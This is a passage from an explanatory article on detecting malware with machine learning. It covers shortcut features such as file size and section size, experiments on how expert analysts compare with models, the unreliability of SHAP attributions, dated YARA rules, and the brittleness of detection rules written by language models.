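- An entropy image records the entropy of a 256-byte window as it moves through the file.

The 10,010 unpacked files fell into 14 classes of equal size, two of them harmless. Six tools produced packed versions of some files. Cardeira counts all six as packers, although zlib and ZIP only compress. Cardeira trained the same kind of network separately for each combination of image type and packer, using five-fold cross-validation.

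The networks had two baselines. One was a random forest that used only file size. The other was a count of files with a near-duplicate in a different fold, according to the similarity hash TLSH.

| Files | Size only | Best network | Best network without entropy images | Files with a near-duplicate in another fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mangle | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
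| XOR | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 54.5% |
| UPX | 98.3% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 56.9% |
| zlib | 95.0% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 0% |
| ZIP | 94.0% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| MPRESS | 52.5% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 0% |

Each baseline would mislead an analyst who used it alone. File size identifies the class of 95% of the zlib files, but an analyst who checked only for near-duplicates would find none and consider the files a clean test. The size baseline shows that a shortcut was available but not that the networks used it, because on the same files networks given the other three kinds of picture reached at most 55.1%.

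Covering parts of the image also gave misleading results. When Cardeira blacked out the top row of the entropy images, accuracy on ZIP files fell from 100% to 52%, and blacking out four rows reduced it to 7%, the level of guessing. The drop probably came from the dark rows themselves, which the network had hardly ever seen because compressed files produce almost uniformly bright images. Dependence on the first few bytes of the file is a less likely explanation, since a ZIP header fills at most two pixels. When Cardeira cut ten rows from the bottom of every image and retrained the network, accuracy stayed at 99.8%. This retraining tested only the bottom edge, so the explanation for the top edge rests on the argument about the header.

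Cardeira concludes that no single diagnostic is enough and that the networks probably combined shortcuts with real features of the families. The MPRESS files best support the second conclusion, because size alone classifies them poorly and none are near-duplicates. The evidence from one MPRESS family, Botnet, is weaker than it looks. Its files are about 95 KB and the others 25 to 29 KB, and even the network using transition plots recognised it perfectly. Cardeira takes this as real learning because the plot always has the same dimensions, but a larger file still fills more of the grid. If the compressed bytes are close to random, a 27 KB file fills about a third of the 65,536 cells and a 95 KB file about three-quarters.

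The origin of the files is undisclosed. The variants are synthetic, which may exaggerate both the size differences and the near-duplicates. Cardeira also found signs that the XOR files had not been encrypted properly and draws no conclusions from them.

### Evidence from outside the build

Most of these tests examine the value itself, but an analyst can also look for traces left by a different process. If files with a 183,296-byte section also contact the same server, or decrypt to payloads with the same unusual text, the link between them no longer depends on one number. The server is useful evidence because an operator can change it without rebuilding the payload, or the reverse. A second number from the section table adds much less because the same build process sets both.

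The *Trident* results suggest that the case for calling a file malicious strengthens quickly when different signs agree. *Trident* grouped rules that described the same behaviour and counted how many groups each file matched. Among files that matched one group, 1,463 were malicious and 439 harmless. For two groups the counts were 1,306 and 59, and for six they were 1,122 and 3.

### What experts look at and what models use

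When people judge an unknown program, they tend to start with what it does. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) studied this with an online game in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*. The 110 players, 38 experts and 72 novices, had an hour to decide whether each of 20 programs was malicious. Every report began blank, and players chose which of 15 sets of information to open, such as network traffic or section details, losing a point for each.

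On average, experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly and novices 13.7. Both groups opened about four sets of information per program and preferred the same ones. The researchers also trained two models, a random forest and a neural network, on 21,944 sandbox reports. The models classified 17 and 16 of the game's programs correctly. The table ranks some of the 13 kinds of information available to both people and models.

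| Information | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes started | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Files read and written | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Digital signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Header details | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Sections | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The models relied most on the programs' resources, which experts opened least. Resources can be informative, because Aonzo and colleagues found that malware often hides programs or large blocks of data among them. One of the game's programs did this, and 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had never opened its resources. An expert's surprise at a feature is therefore a reason to test it, but it does not prove that the feature is a shortcut.

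The comparison also led players and models to favour different information. Players had to pay for every set, so they looked for the few that would reveal a program's purpose, while the models received everything at once. At least one kind of behaviour was missing from 83% of the training reports, often because the program did not need it. File properties are nearly always present, which makes them easier for a model to learn from.

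Aonzo and colleagues then retrained the models on the kinds of information that experts used most and tested them with only what the five best experts had opened for each program. With five kinds of information, one model classified four of eight programs correctly and the other three, while the experts got all eight. With seven kinds, each model got five of 13. The seven-feature models still did well in cross-validation on complete reports, so the test mainly shows how badly they handled missing information, which the researchers had filled in with the most common values.

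People could also draw on outside knowledge. Both models missed a program that contacted a malicious domain, while all the experts who recognised it had opened the network traffic.

### What an attribution can show

Aonzo and colleagues ranked the models' features with SHAP, the most widely used attribution method in this field. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output when added. Because the model needs a value for every feature, the analyst must choose substitute values for the features not yet added.

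The interventional version fills the gaps with values from other files picked at random. It gives no credit to features the model does not use, but it runs the model on files that could not exist, such as one with a 183,296-byte section and a total length of 40,000 bytes. The conditional version uses only values that occur together in real data, but it can credit features the model does not use.

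The constructed example shows the size of this effect. Take a rule that outputs 1 for a section size of 183,296 and 0 otherwise. Across the 10,000 files its average output is 0.095. Now consider the system function that 90% of the campaign's files and 20% of the others import. If size and import are otherwise unrelated, the rule's average output among files that import the function is about 0.317. For a campaign file with both traits, conditional SHAP gives the import

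½ × (0.317 − 0.095) ≈ 0.11

out of a total credit of 0.905. The rule never checks the import, yet the import receives 12% of the credit, because knowing about it helps to predict the size. In a collection where the function is more common outside the campaign than in it, the same credit would be negative.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that if m features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit. A PE file records several sizes that are correlated, so a classifier that depends heavily on one of them can appear to depend a little on each.

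Mohseni and colleagues tested how duplicate features affect credit by adding exact copies of 20 features to the EMBER data. With LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, the credit of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, and accuracy did not change. With XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, while others gained credit. The researchers describe the detector as fixed, but they explain the XGBoost pattern by how it chooses between identical columns, which happens during training. The trees may therefore have used the copies, and some of the credit may have moved because the model had changed. Either way, a low score for one size feature does not show that the classifier ignores size.

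*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reviews evidence that SHAP's results depend on how a feature is represented, and that the results of LIME, another common explanation method, depend on its random sampling. Different methods also often disagree about the same prediction.

Surrogate trees can be unstable, as Mohammed and Zhang's were on EMBER, and even a tree that agrees closely with a classifier can miss a rare campaign. In the constructed example, the size rule flags 317 of the million files in the stream, so a surrogate that ignores section sizes could still agree with the classifier on 99.97% of them.

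Attributions help analysts choose which features to examine, since they can pick out a section size from thousands of inputs. But even a perfect attribution could show only that the classifier used the size, not whether the size is a sound basis for classification.

### A dated rule instead of a permanent feature

The test results for 183,296 support a position between the two camps. The size has a known cause and links files from one build, and other evidence can confirm the link. However, it no longer identifies the campaign's files once the operator rebuilds the payload. An analyst can therefore put it in a rule with a date and a purpose, or use it to decide which files to examine first, while keeping it out of a general detector.

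An artefact that produces too many false positives for automatic blocking can still be useful for triage. An analyst who examines the 317 files flagged in the stream of a million finds that about one in three belongs to the campaign, compared with one in 10,000 across the whole stream. A product that deleted all 317 would remove 222 unrelated files, some of them probably harmless. Marais, Quertier and Barrué (2025) take a similar view of a file's general properties in *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis*. An odd compilation date or high entropy can raise suspicion but cannot settle whether a file is malicious.

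Sizes are also useful as a first filter. Trail of Bits' *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, a guide to the newer version of YARA, advises authors to check the file's total size first because this takes almost no computation, and to leave conditions that require parsing the file until last. It also recommends running every rule on harmless files before using it.

Rules need expiry dates because people rarely remove old ones. In *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public repositories, of which only about 94,400 were distinct. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository was 1,525 days (4.2 years), though this may be overstated because the researchers could date changes only to whole files. When an author corrects a rule, copies in other repositories stay unchanged.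 An old rule can still find old malware, but a rule for one build's section size would probably have stopped working years before most of its copies appeared.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also ran widely shared rules on about 4,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless files. An automatic checker had given these rules an average quality score of 99 out of 100, but the checker examines how a rule is written, not what it matches. One rule that looks for Base64 text raised 1,337 false alarms, and another that checks for a common system function raised 372. One of the best rules combined specific bytes of code with conditions on the file's sections and raised none.

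Once a detector's trees contain the two thresholds around 183,296, the thresholds stay there until it is retrained, and few people would know to look for them. An analyst can avoid this by keeping exact values in a separate list with dates and giving the detector only coarse sizes.

### Rules written by language models

Language models now write detection rules, and a model that sees only one sample may copy incidental details from it into the rule. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem in rules for malicious emails. Their system, ADÉ, wrote each rule from one example email. They compared 11 of these rules with the human rules that had caught the same emails, using about 45,000 messages.

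Each rule received a brittleness score from 0 to 100. Exact matches on addresses, domains or hashes raised the score, and conditions on behaviour or approximate matches lowered it. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 and the human-written rules 68.8. The human-written rules had much greater coverage, with 3,345 correct matches and 66 false ones, compared with 740 and 16 for ADÉ's.

One of ADÉ's rules required the recipient's address to appear inside an attachment. This condition seems to come from the example email and is apparently absent from the human rule. The comparison favours the human rule writers, who had worked from many emails. The score also counts kinds of conditions and does not test whether a rule still works when the email changes. Bertiger and colleagues work for the company that sells the system.

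*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) tested rules that a language model wrote for network traffic. The model's rules scored 0.67 and the human rules 0.75 on how well they carried over to unseen samples of the same family. *Trident* discarded about 38% of its model's rules, some for matching harmless files and others for technical faults such as invalid syntax. Some of the remaining rules looked for random file names using a pattern that also matched ordinary names.

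None of these experiments measured how often a language model puts an exact section size into a rule for program files. Researchers could find out by giving a model several copies from one build and running its rules on the next build.
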